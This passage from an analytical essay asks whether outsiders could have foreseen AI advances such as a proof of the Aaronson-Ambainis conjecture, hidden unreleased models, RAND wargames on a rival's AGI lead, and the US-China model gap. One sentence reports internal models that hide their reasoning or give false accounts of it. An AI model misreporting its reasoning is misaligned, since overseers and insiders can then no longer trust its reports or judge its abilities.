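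An investigator can separate missing access from poor inference by asking whether the outsider would still have been surprised if she had seen what the insiders saw. For example, Yuen sensibly tested GPT-5.5 on his open problem, but he could learn nothing from that test about OpenAI's better model.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how secrecy can hide who is capable of what. The conjecture is nearly two decades old and implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this to a claim about polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial varies enough, flipping some single bit must change its value noticeably, however many bits there are.

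Aaronson had expected OpenAI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), he writes that he was surprised not to find it among the company's October proofs, since OpenAI had surely tried. On 6 November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) explains that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it.

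Few outsiders would have predicted that PSI would produce the proof, but someone who expected it from an Anthropic model was right about the model and wrong only about who was using it. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's system contributed, so it is unclear how wrong that prediction was. Investigators should therefore ask separately who trained the model, who built the system around it, and who ran it.

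Secrecy also affected when people could learn of the proof. PSI told Aaronson about it several weeks before the announcement, and he had to keep it to himself. During those weeks, another expert could have reasonably but wrongly concluded from the proof's absence from OpenAI's release that the conjecture was still too hard for AI.

Lack of access does not explain all of the surprise. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers too, and she describes internal models that hide their reasoning or give false accounts of it, so even insiders may misjudge them. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes his reaction on 24 November to OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication cannot be faster than a certain limit. He already knew that unreleased models had solved many famous problems. He was shocked because he had never expected a limit of this kind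 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. His mistake was at least partly about the problem's difficulty, so more access to the model beforehand might not have corrected it.

### A rival's sudden lead

Governments worry about this kind of surprise because a rival might gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might lead to the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that one attack could prevent any retaliation. He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers.

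RAND has rehearsed such a situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have built it already and asked for help. Participants had to judge technical claims they could not quickly check. Those who thought the first to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercise shows what officials might do if they believe in such an advantage, but not whether the advantage would exist.

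*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more sceptical. It argues that a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power, a process that could be slow or fail. It also notes that there may be no single, observable moment when artificial general intelligence arrives. In that case, a government could fall behind without a Sputnik moment to alert it.

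How long a lead lasts matters as much as who has it. The United States launched its own satellite about four months after Sputnik, and R1 came out about four months after o1. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best public American models. The gap varies by skill, and for Kimi K3 it was much wider in hacking than on popular benchmarks.

The gap is also larger when measured against unreleased models. OpenAI had o1 before releasing it, so the gap between o1 and R1 was at least the four months between their releases. If an open-weight model matches an American model that came out five months ago, and the American company had been using that model for four months before release, the real delay is nine months. But Chinese companies may be holding back stronger models too, so outsiders can't determine the true gap from public models alone.

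### Who could have avoided the surprise

The four questions about avoidability have different answers for different groups, even when the event is the same.

| Group | That a Chinese company could match o1 by January 2025 | What unreleased models could do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Avoidable, and most seem to have avoided it | They could infer that stronger models existed, but not what those models could do |
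| Officials | Avoidable at little cost | Partly avoidable, if they obtained access |
| Investors | Mostly avoidable, including the misreading of the cost | Partly avoidable, through companies' disclosures |
| The public | Hard to avoid without better reporting | Mostly unavoidable |

Researchers had the V3 report a month before R1. It described a Chinese model close to the American leaders and mentioned a reasoning model in the same family, which was much stronger evidence of what was coming than a general rise in Chinese investment. They could still have been surprised by exactly how good R1 was. Unreleased models are harder to predict. After Anthropic's disclosure in August, researchers had no good reason to assume that the best public model was the best one in existence, but they could not have known which conjectures would be settled.

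Officials could have used the same report, or asked someone who had read it. They only needed to expect that some Chinese company would catch up soon, not that it would be DeepSeek. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since the sensible precaution was a briefing and a second look at the chip rules. Unlike other outsiders, governments can also reduce the problem of secrecy by negotiating or requiring access to unreleased models. CNAS recommends that the American government develop a way to track both the resources that go into AI and the performance of the leading systems.

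An investor could have avoided the surprise without making money from it. An analyst could have read in December that the $5.576 million left out earlier research, and so not mistaken it for the full cost of a rival to OpenAI. But to profit, she would also have had to predict that other people would make that mistake, and when. If she sold her Nvidia shares after every impressive Chinese paper, and each false alarm cost her 1%, avoiding one fall of 17% would pay for 17 false alarms. Whether that would have been a good policy depends on how many such papers there were.

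Nobody could reasonably expect the public to read technical reports, and many people had no expectations about DeepSeek until its app topped the charts. Journalists could have told them about V3 in December, but they can't report on a model whose existence a company keeps secret unless someone inside the company talks.
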